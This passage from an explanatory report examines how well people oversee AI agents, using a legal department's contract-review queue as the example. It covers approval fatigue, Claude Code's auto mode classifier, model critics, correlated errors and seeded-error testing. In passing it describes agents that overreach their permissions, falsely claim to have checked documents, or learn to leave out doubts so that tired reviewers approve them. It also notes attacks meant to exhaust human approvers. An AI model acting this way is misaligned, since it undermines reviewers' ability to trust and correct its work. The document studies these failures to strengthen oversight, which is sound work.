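Anthropic was promoting the automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful. A permission prompt also interrupts someone who is trying to do a different job, whereas reviewing is the lawyer's job. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% is weak evidence of how an automated check would do on a subtle contract. The department shouldn't use 13.6% as an estimate of how many errors its lawyers will catch, but it should take seriously that people can approve something plainly wrong when nothing leads them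 to expect it.

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Plans are in ordinary language and concern what the user wants, so people probably read them more closely. They may also reject a plan because they have thought of something better, not because they caught an error. The low rejection rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most of them were probably for harmless commands.

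What users do to avoid the prompts is better evidence of inattention. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Some users in the damage reports collected by Zhong and colleagues had also switched them off. A lawyer can't switch off her queue, but approving contracts in bulk has nearly the same effect.

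Someone outside the company could exploit this habit too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Similarly, a supplier could send nine trivial contract amendments, then a tenth that lowers its own liability.

Reviewers may not notice their own lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident even when they missed these faults. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the fault but misread it. Relying on reviewers to report when their attention has slipped would therefore be unwise.

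### Whether reviewers relax or agents improve

A single session can't show what happens over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
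| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points while comments fell by 22%. These figures group everyone's reviews by experience, so the most active reviewers may count for more in the later groups. Splitting each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half shows a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This figure is safer because it compares the same people. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

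This looks like habituation, but the agents could also have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more. The suppliers of all four main agents updated them during the year. Yu and colleagues tried several ways to tell the two explanations apart:

- They estimated separately how approvals changed with a reviewer's experience and with the calendar date. Experience mattered and the date hardly did, whereas better agents should have produced a change by date. But for any one reviewer, experience and date rise together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so this separation is fragile.
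- They compared agents' code with code written by people for the same projects. Monthly approval of the agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of people's code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient about everything, but better agents would produce the same pattern.
- They checked the size of the submissions, which stayed about the same. The later ones were apparently not easier to review for being shorter, though they could still have been better.
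- They looked at people who reviewed more than one agent. Approvals of three agents rose by similar amounts, which suggests that the change was in the reviewers. The numbers were small, however, and approvals of a fourth agent fell.

Yu and colleagues rely most on the number of comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote as many as before. The researchers argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agent would still inspect its work as closely. But fewer comments don't necessarily mean less careful inspection, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and someone can read carefully without writing anything.

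Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks a measure of code quality. It shows that reviewers approved more and commented less, but not that they missed more errors. Similarly, a legal department that saw its approvals rise from 90% to 95% couldn't tell whether its reviewers were missing more errors unless it knew which proposals were wrong.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

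Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim than Yu and colleagues, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Judging an agent's work takes subject knowledge, suspicion and a sense of what is going on, and people keep these up by doing the work themselves. When an agent does the work, the overseer mostly watches and approves, so she gets less practice at all three. She needs them most when the agent fails, which happens rarely and in unfamiliar ways.

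The lawyer knew to look in the annexes of the warehouse contract because she had read many contracts in which an annex changed the main terms. A trainee who joins the department next year may review thousands of proposals without ever reading a whole contract. Mitchell and colleagues consider this a particular danger, since people who learn a job with an agent's help may never learn to check the agent's work.

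The evidence that reviewing erodes people's skills is only suggestive. It includes research on skill loss in other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of drifting away from the code they review, and early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. None of it comes from following professional reviewers of agents' decisions over several years. The argument is plausible for a lawyer who only reviews, but weaker for one who also negotiates her own contracts.

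One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs a person to authorise actions over many steps, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. For example, a lawyer who has seen the agent skip an annex three times will surely start checking the annexes.

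Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation helps only someone who still has the skill and attention to question it. Their reply is convincing for this queue because a lawyer who has stopped reading the top of the page will miss the line "Annex 3 not opened", and changing the layout won't give her more working hours.

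The last objection is that developers will make agents so reliable that nobody needs to check them. Existing laws and safety rules require oversight now, and nobody has yet demonstrated the advances such reliability depends on. Developers also train models partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of fluent, confident answers whether or not they are right.

### When approvals train the agent

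Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that follows from this last point. A tired reviewer approves proposals that are easy to skim. If the developer treats those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour such proposals, and reviewers will then look at them even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval is used as a measure of correctness.

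Suppose the contract agent sometimes writes "I could not confirm that the annexes are consistent with clause 14" and sometimes leaves the doubt out. Busy lawyers accept the version without the doubt more often because it gives them nothing to follow up. An agent trained on their decisions would learn to leave the doubt out. This is another reason to have ordinary software supply the line about unopened documents, since training the agent can't remove that line.

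Mitchell and colleagues don't measure such a loop, but there is some evidence that approvals don't always reflect careful review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. The paper warns that this matters for systems that use past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking.

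The department should therefore ask its supplier whether the lawyers' approvals are used in training or in setting permissions. If they are, plain approvals shouldn't count. Contracts that a lawyer has read in full are much better material, and so are proposals that she corrected, giving a reason.

### Choosing among the remedies

The most direct way to keep reviewers attentive is to send them fewer cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that sending her more cases can make the outcome less safe. This result comes from a model, not from observing reviewers, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for the selective queue.

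For the remaining cases, managers can change how the work is organised. Nobody appears to have tested any of the following six remedies on people who review agents' decisions, so all the support for them comes from other work or from argument.

| Remedy | What it should help with | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Session limits | Fatigue | Radar and laboratory studies in favour; large studies of breast screening mostly against |
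| Breaks | Fatigue | Laboratory studies, mostly in favour; airport baggage screening |
| Rotation | Habituation, fatigue | Recommendations only |
| Grouping or mixing cases | Rare errors, habituation | Visual search experiments, indirectly |
| Unassisted practice | Loss of skill | Research on lost skills in other automation |
| No speed targets | Time pressure | Practitioners' accounts; baggage screening under high load |

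**Session limits and breaks.** During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and laboratory studies have often found a similar decline. Regulators responded with rules such as a break every 20 to 30 minutes for baggage screeners at European airports.

Evidence from real work is less clear. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. As experts read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected did not measurably fall. They also got faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. In part of the data, two experts read the same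 cases in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so easier cases at the end can't explain it.

A study of Norwegian cancer screening found that detections fell slightly as sessions went on, by about 5% over the first 100 cases. In baggage screening, people who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as people who worked for 20 minutes at a time.

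Unlike the lawyers, the English experts worked at their own pace and looked at every image themselves, with no agent's proposal to accept. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about fatigue but very little about habituation to a machine's suggestions. The experts' typical case also took about half a minute, whereas a lawyer on the selective queue would spend six hours on 30 long documents, an average of 12 minutes each.

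A fixed limit of, say, 30 minutes is poorly suited to contracts because it would interrupt a lawyer during her third case. She should be free to stop between cases without being penalized in the software. The department should also check whether she catches fewer errors late in the day, since she may not notice this herself. If she does catch fewer, the department could split the six hours with other work.

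**Rotation.** Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. If individual reviewers become more approving of every agent they review, as Yu and colleagues' small comparison suggests, then moving a lawyer to another agent's queue won't help much, and she would need a spell of ordinary legal work instead. The drawback of rotation is lost expertise, since a lawyer who reviews software contracts for a year learns where suppliers hide unfavourable terms.

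Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look at any long run of approvals from one person. The threshold for a long run needs to be set sensibly, because a lawyer who catches 80% of the errors and never objects to a sound proposal will still approve all 30 of the day's contracts about once every 13 days. With three such lawyers, at least one will do so on roughly one day in five. Such a run justifies rechecking a few contracts but not reprimanding anyone.

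**Grouping or mixing cases.** A lawyer who reviews ten similar contracts in a row can keep one set of requirements in mind and notice when a clause differs, but can also easily stop reading carefully. Grouping contracts by type but keeping the groups short is a reasonable compromise, although no experiment has established the right length.

The research on rare targets gives firmer guidance about the ten contracts the department picks at random each day. Only about one in 70 of the proposals for these contracts is wrong, compared with one in nine for the contracts selected for their risk. If the page marked the random contracts as "random sample", or they all came at the end of the day, lawyers would expect to find no errors and probably look less hard. These contracts should therefore be unmarked and spread among the others.

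The department could also start each session with two or three past contracts that contain known errors, and show the lawyer the answers afterwards. In visual search, a short period of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report a target, and the effect lasted into the next period, when targets were rare. The warm-up should cover several kinds of error, since the benefit may not carry over from one kind to another. It would take around half an hour of review time, so the department should test whether it works on contracts before adopting it.

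**Unassisted practice.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Once a week, each lawyer could read one of the randomly chosen contracts in full, with the agent's proposal hidden until she has decided. This takes 30 minutes instead of 12, and the difference is 1% of her weekly review time. No one knows how much practice it takes to preserve a skill like this, but a trainee certainly needs more than one contract a week. The exercise also gives the department some dependable answers that it needs for other purposes.

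A target of 30 contracts a day pushes a lawyer to spend 12 minutes on each, even one that needs 40. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and reward careful review instead. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 baggage screeners whose performance declined over time mainly when the bags came quickly.

Even without the target, the lawyers will feel the same pressure if 90 contracts still arrive each day. So the department also needs the cap on total review time described earlier, so that extra contracts wait and the lawyers don't shorten each review to fit them in.

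## Adding automated checks and second opinions

Software checks the last contract of the day the same way it checked the first, so it should run every check it can do reliably before a lawyer opens the case. The simplest checks establish facts, such as whether a quoted clause exists. More complex checks involve judgement and can mislead a reviewer as well as help her.

The table applies five kinds of check to the warehouse contract and to a harder version in which the agent opened Annex 3 but overlooked the limit on liability.

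| Check | Annex 3 never opened | Annex 3 opened, limit overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on quotations and sums | Finds nothing, because clause 14 says what the agent claims | Finds nothing |
| Comparison with the log | Finds the unopened annex | Finds nothing |
| Classifier that blocks kinds of action | Misses the annex, but could hold the email | The same |
| Second model that criticises the proposal | Could find the limit, if it receives all four documents | The same |
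| Human expert | Finds the limit if she reads the annexes | The same |

Comparing two lists is enough to catch the original mistake, so the department doesn't need to pay for a second model. A critic or an expert could be worth the cost for the harder version.

### What fixed rules can establish

Fixed rules work well for questions with one right answer. Software can search the agreement for the words the agent quotes, add up a price list, or check whether a document is the latest version on file. If it can't read a scanned page, it should report "could not check" rather than "wrong".

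AI agents catch some kinds of error in legal citations much more reliably than others. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from US court briefs and asked AI agents to find them using a case-law database and web search. Most of the agents found over 80% of the citations to non-existent cases, and over 80% of those that paired a case with the wrong name. GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of judgments often lack the official page numbers.

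The agents also raised many false alarms. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors. Some false alarms came from agents assuming that a citation was made up because it wasn't in the database. Of 132 genuine citations that the database lacked, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

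False alarms would be a bigger problem in the contract queue, where errors are rarer. A checker that catches 80% of wrong proposals and also flags 10% of sound ones would flag about 38 of the 300 contracts on a normal day, and 29 of those would be sound. The flags would still be an excellent way to choose contracts for the 90 review places. But if they appeared as warnings on the case page, about three in four would be wrong, and the lawyers would soon ignore them.

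Even a genuine quotation may not support the agent's conclusion. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes commercial legal research tools that cite real cases for principles those cases don't contain. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the source supports it for the right jurisdiction, date and court, among other things. An automated rule can check a date, but deciding whether clause 14 settles the supplier's liability takes legal judgement.

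### Comparing the agent's account with the log

To simplify this comparison, the department can have the agent complete a short form with each proposal, listing the documents it reviewed, the searches it ran and the messages it sent. Software then checks the form against the log, which would expose an agent that falsely claimed to have reviewed every annex. It also checks the log against what the task required, as the document check on the case page does.

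Only the second comparison catches the mistake in the warehouse case. The agent never claimed to have read Annex 3, so an accurate form would match the log.

The form has fixed fields because software can't easily compare free text with a log. A language model could extract the claims from the agent's written reasons, but it might miss or misread one. When a comparison fails, the software can name the gap and return the case to the agent once, then send it to a lawyer if the gap remains. The lawyer should see that the case was returned, because an agent that had to be told to open an annex may have read it carelessly.

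### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, takes over routine approvals using a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, here "allow" and "block". According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

The classifier checks only some actions. An organisation can forbid some actions or require a person to approve them, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that those rules apply first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits to files within the project also skip the check, because the user can review them afterwards. The classifier examines most of the rest, including web requests and commands to the computer.

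Anthropic's automated check makes a quick first decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders only the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive rationale couldn't influence the decision.

More than 20 standard rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or skip a review that protects other people's work. The classifier treats anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

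Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 such actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The contract agent's email also exceeds its permission, since being allowed to ask suppliers for documents doesn't cover making a statement about contract terms.

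Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. Anthropic reports that in tests with the safety start-up Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic commissioned or ran all these tests on its own product. The classifier did far better than the paid testers described earlier, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

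A legal department could use a similar classifier to hold any outgoing message that comments on contract terms. It would not help with the annex, because auto mode lets agents read files without a check. The classifier never receives tool results either, so it wouldn't have the list of annexes. And like an approval step, it has nothing to block when the agent skips a document.

### Critics and debates between models

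The department could also give a second model all four documents and ask it to criticise the proposal. Researchers have studied a related method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 over 896 sessions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran several experiments that tested 507 people in total on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. All the questions in both studies had two possible answers.

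| Share of correct judgments, before and after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, while a single adviser did not. The 16-point gain in the second study is less impressive than it sounds, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. The study was designed so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

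In Rahman and colleagues' study, the single adviser often misled people who were right at first. When it argued against them, only 49% still gave the right answer at the end. When people were wrong at first and the adviser was right, 75% ended up with the right answer. A lone critic in the contract queue would probably have similar effects, correcting some of the lawyers' mistakes but causing others.

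None of these participants judged work in their own profession. Sessions in the COVID-19 study also took about 11 minutes, nearly all the time a lawyer has to review a contract. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Debate therefore seems worth trying on a few large contracts but not on the whole queue.

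A simple critic is useful mainly when it knows or notices something the reviewer doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges, found that critics helped only when they had an advantage that the judge could use. When critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a bad answer and rarely invented an objection. A critic's approval of the warehouse proposal would therefore be weak evidence that it is sound. Because models are weak at finding omissions unless someone asks about them, the department should ask the critic for the lowest liability limit in any of the documents and where it appears, not just whether it agrees.

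In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, about the same share as a second human did. Roughly a quarter of the AI's points were ones no human reviewer had raised, but it also made more incorrect points than the top-rated human. A critic like this could give the lawyer new things to check, but some of them would waste her time.

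### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second check seems to promise a large gain. Suppose a lawyer and a checker each miss 20% of errors, and the lawyer corrects everything the checker finds. Errors then get through only when both miss them:

Errors missed by both = share the checker misses × share of those that the lawyer also misses

If the lawyer and the checker each miss 20% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 20% × 20% = 4%. Of the nine errors in the daily selective queue, an average of 0.36 would get through, or about one every three days. But if the lawyer stops looking whenever the checker finds nothing, she misses everything it misses. The joint miss rate is then 20% × 100% = 20%, or 1.8 errors a day, the same as if she had worked alone. If she defers in half the cases, the joint miss rate is 12%. If the checker misses 30% and she always defers,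 the joint miss rate is 30%, which is worse than if she had worked alone.

Checkers can also make the same mistakes when nobody defers, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. AI models share many of these errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses. The models made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent checkers each erred on 8% of cases, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%.

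The researchers also estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Their main panel had ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompt styles each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single model outperformed its panel of nine.

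Using a checker from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same provider and those from different ones. Combining leading models with smaller ones gave more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate. A check that uses no language model, such as the comparison with the log, is a safer addition than another model because it doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

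### Showing a finding before or after the reviewer decides

Hospitals have long used second checks that aren't independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on medication checks, reports that observers saw nurses carry out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse start from the original order.

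Experts also move towards AI advice after they have formed an opinion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, experts who had already made an assessment shifted about halfway towards the AI's on average, and they shifted further under time pressure. Recording an expert's view first therefore preserves what she thought, but doesn't guarantee that she will keep to it when she is right.

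*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, found no significant difference in diagnostic scores between consulting an AI system first and consulting it second. Compared with clinicians who used conventional resources, those who consulted the AI first scored 9.9 points higher, and those who consulted it second scored 6.8 points higher. But overall scores may not show what happens when the AI is wrong, and those cases matter most to a reviewer.

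The department can treat facts and opinions differently. The line about unopened documents should be visible from the start, but the critic's opinion should stay hidden until the lawyer has decided, at least on high-stakes contracts. Hiding the opinion is especially important when it is "no concerns found", because the arithmetic above no longer holds if she relies on the absence of a warning. Hiding only the all-clears wouldn't work, because she would soon learn that no warning meant the critic had found no concerns.

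If the critic objects after the reviewer has chosen "accept", the page should reopen the case and show the objection with the relevant passage. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies a similar approach to summaries of witness testimony, pointing legal professionals to omissions and unsupported claims they can verify.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates another arrangement, in which a person decides every case first and consults the AI only when unsure. This approach did well in the simulation, but it adds work. It would not have helped with the warehouse contract, because a lawyer who had read clause 14 and didn't know about Annex 3 would have felt sure and so would not have consulted the AI.

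### Recognising when to call a specialist

Some questions are beyond both the checks and the reviewer. The department's lawyers know supplier contracts, but judging an agreement may require expertise in foreign law, tax or data protection. Such an agreement needs a specialist who reads the documents without seeing the agent's or the critic's opinion.

An automated checker can be wrong even when it reports high confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI systems on Indian contract law and found that they struggled with changes to legislation. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10, but its high-confidence error rate was 31.7%, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI's errors often came from applying rules from before an amendment. If a second model relied on the same outdated law, it would agree with the first and miss the error.

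A reviewer may also not notice when she knows too little to judge a decision. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people difficult questions about films. The AI advice, when available, was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, where the advice appeared automatically and wrong answers cost money, the figures were 39% and 7%. Where the researchers measured confidence, it roughly doubled with AI advice.

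Film trivia is a long way from law, and lawyers have professional reasons to admit what they don't know. Still, a lawyer who would have said "I don't know Dutch law" might feel less need to say so after reading a fluent paragraph about it. The department should therefore base referrals on signs that don't depend on how confident she feels:

- Another country's law governs the contract, or the contract falls in a field that she doesn't practise.
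- The answer depends on a law that has changed recently.
- The agent and the critic cite different genuine clauses, and she can't establish which one prevails.
- With the agent's proposal closed, she can't explain in her own words why the term is acceptable.

The software can detect the first sign before she opens the case, if the department records each lawyer's fields. She has to judge the others herself. Low confidence is another reason to refer the case, but high confidence doesn't make a referral unnecessary. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right only 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

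The lawyer doesn't need a specialist to see that one month's fees in the warehouse contract are less than a year's, but might need one if the supplier argued that Dutch law overrides the limit in Annex 3. The lawyer should then send the documents with an open question, such as "How much would the supplier owe us for lost data?", because asking "Do you agree that we can accept this?" would show the specialist which answer is expected.

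## Measuring whether the review catches errors

So far the department has only assumed that a lawyer with 12 minutes catches 80% of the wrong proposals she sees. If the true figure were 50%, the selective queue would catch 4.5 errors a day, fewer than the 4.8 the lawyers would catch by skimming everything. The daily statistics wouldn't show this, because an error that a lawyer approves looks the same in the records as a sound contract.

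Few organisations seem to measure whether their reviewers catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that leading AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted faults. They found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. The closest is Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, which used paid testers. Research has a similar gap. Dhanorkar and colleagues say that most work on oversight is either purely conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

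### What approvals, overrides and minutes leave open

Suppose two lawyers each review 30 contracts, three of them with wrong proposals. One lawyer rejects the three wrong proposals, while the other approves them and rejects three sound ones. Both have an approval rate of 90% and an override rate of 10%, and both may have spent 12 minutes per contract.

An override rate can still show that someone isn't reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it, and recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate. Over 30 working days, each lawyer sees about 900 contracts, about 90 of them with wrong proposals. If she overrides only ten, she has missed at least 80. But 90 overrides wouldn't show that she had caught the 90 wrong proposals. The comparison also needs a current error rate, since overrides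 should fall when the agent improves.

Time per case also doesn't show whether the review catches errors. A lawyer can spend 12 minutes on a contract and still miss the limit in Annex 3. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the linked list, speed and confidence changed, but accuracy did not change meaningfully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking time per case, approvals per hour and override rate alongside the detection of seeded errors. On their own, the first three measures can only suggest where to look for a problem.

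### Three rates and the data they need

A decision is released when it takes effect, whether a lawyer approved it or nobody looked at it. The department needs three rates:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong decisions that reviewers recognise ÷ wrong decisions they see | Known errors, reviewed under normal conditions |
| False rejection rate | Right decisions that reviewers reject ÷ right decisions they see | Known sound cases, reviewed under normal conditions |
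| Released error rate | Wrong decisions that take effect ÷ all decisions that take effect | Full readings of random samples, from both approved and unreviewed decisions |

All three depend on knowing the right answer, which the queue doesn't contain. When a lawyer approves a bad contract, the company may find out only after a loss, perhaps years later.

A high detection rate is easy to achieve by rejecting everything, so it means little without the false rejection rate. Airport baggage screeners differ widely in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found needless alarm rates from 0% to 19% among 333 of them. They recommend a measure that combines the two rates:

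d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A lawyer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of sound proposals has a d′ of about 2.5. One who catches 90% of errors but rejects 15% of sound proposals has a d′ of about 2.3. The second lawyer rejects proposals more readily but is slightly worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. The company might still prefer her results because she misses fewer errors.

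However, even a low rate of false rejections can affect many contracts. About 2,430 of the 2,700 contracts the lawyers review in 30 days have sound proposals. If the lawyers reject 5% of these, they send back about 120 contracts unnecessarily.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake, with no real effect, that someone places in the queue to test whether reviewers catch it. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use a version called threat image projection, which Maguire and Dunn evaluated early on for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The software inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories face a comparable test, in which the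 laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't.

The best evidence on how well seeding works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It checked the screeners' scores against 1,184 more realistic covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on seeded images also did better on covert tests, and their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in the seeded score.

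However, screeners found 79% of the real weapons and a larger share of the seeded items. Seeded scores are therefore more useful for comparing groups or months than for estimating what share of real weapons screeners would find.

The lawyers' department could seed its queue like this:

1. A lawyer who doesn't work on the queue takes past contracts, adds a typical agent mistake to each case and changes the names and dates. She also prepares some cases with sound proposals.
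2. A second lawyer reads each case in full and confirms the right answer.
3. The software mixes the cases into the queue at random times, with a trace and a document check like any other.
4. If a reviewer approves a seeded case, the software blocks every effect, including signatures, emails and register entries.
5. As soon as she decides, the page tells her that the case was a test and shows the answer, so that she doesn't contact a real supplier about an invented problem.

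Using whole past contracts to test reviewers is better than inserting errors into live ones. Airports have the same choice for checked luggage, where the system can show a complete stored image of a bag. Buser and colleagues prefer these images because staff can remove unrealistic ones beforehand and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. If a live contract is altered, a lawyer also has to review the real version afterwards. Airport screeners face this problem too, and may assume that a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no test item.

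Planting faults in the review queue tests only the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting them across all of an agent's activity and counting those that get past every automated and human check. For the contract queue, the department would have to plant the faults before the risk score selects cases for review. If the score selects 75% of the planted faults and the lawyers catch 80% of those, the department catches 60% overall.

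### Asking a second lawyer to decide blind

A second review of real cases can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant. The basic method, described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to judge past cases again with enough time and resources and compare the answers with what reviewers caught under their normal load.

For the comparison to be fair, the second lawyer must not see the agent's proposal or the first lawyer's decision. She gets the documents and the policy, and has half an hour to decide. If the two lawyers disagree, a senior lawyer decides without knowing who gave which answer. The sample should include rejections as well as approvals, to measure how often the lawyers object needlessly.

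This method takes a lot of time. In 30 days the lawyers approve about 2,400 contracts, and if their detection rate is 80%, about 54 of those contain missed errors. A hundred second reviews of approved contracts would take 50 hours and find about two contracts with missed errors. That is too few to estimate a detection rate, so the department still needs seeds. But each real error found in a second review can go back into the queue later as a seed, which makes the seeds more realistic.

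### Sampling what nobody reviewed

Lawyers use an "elusion test" to estimate what a document search has missed. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, often from a collection too large to read, so software or a keyword search picks out the likely ones. As Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* explains, someone then reviews a random sample of the documents presumed irrelevant, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. In the case Hunton discusses, the court found the test reasonable and proportionate. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes an order for a sample of about 2,400 documents, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence.

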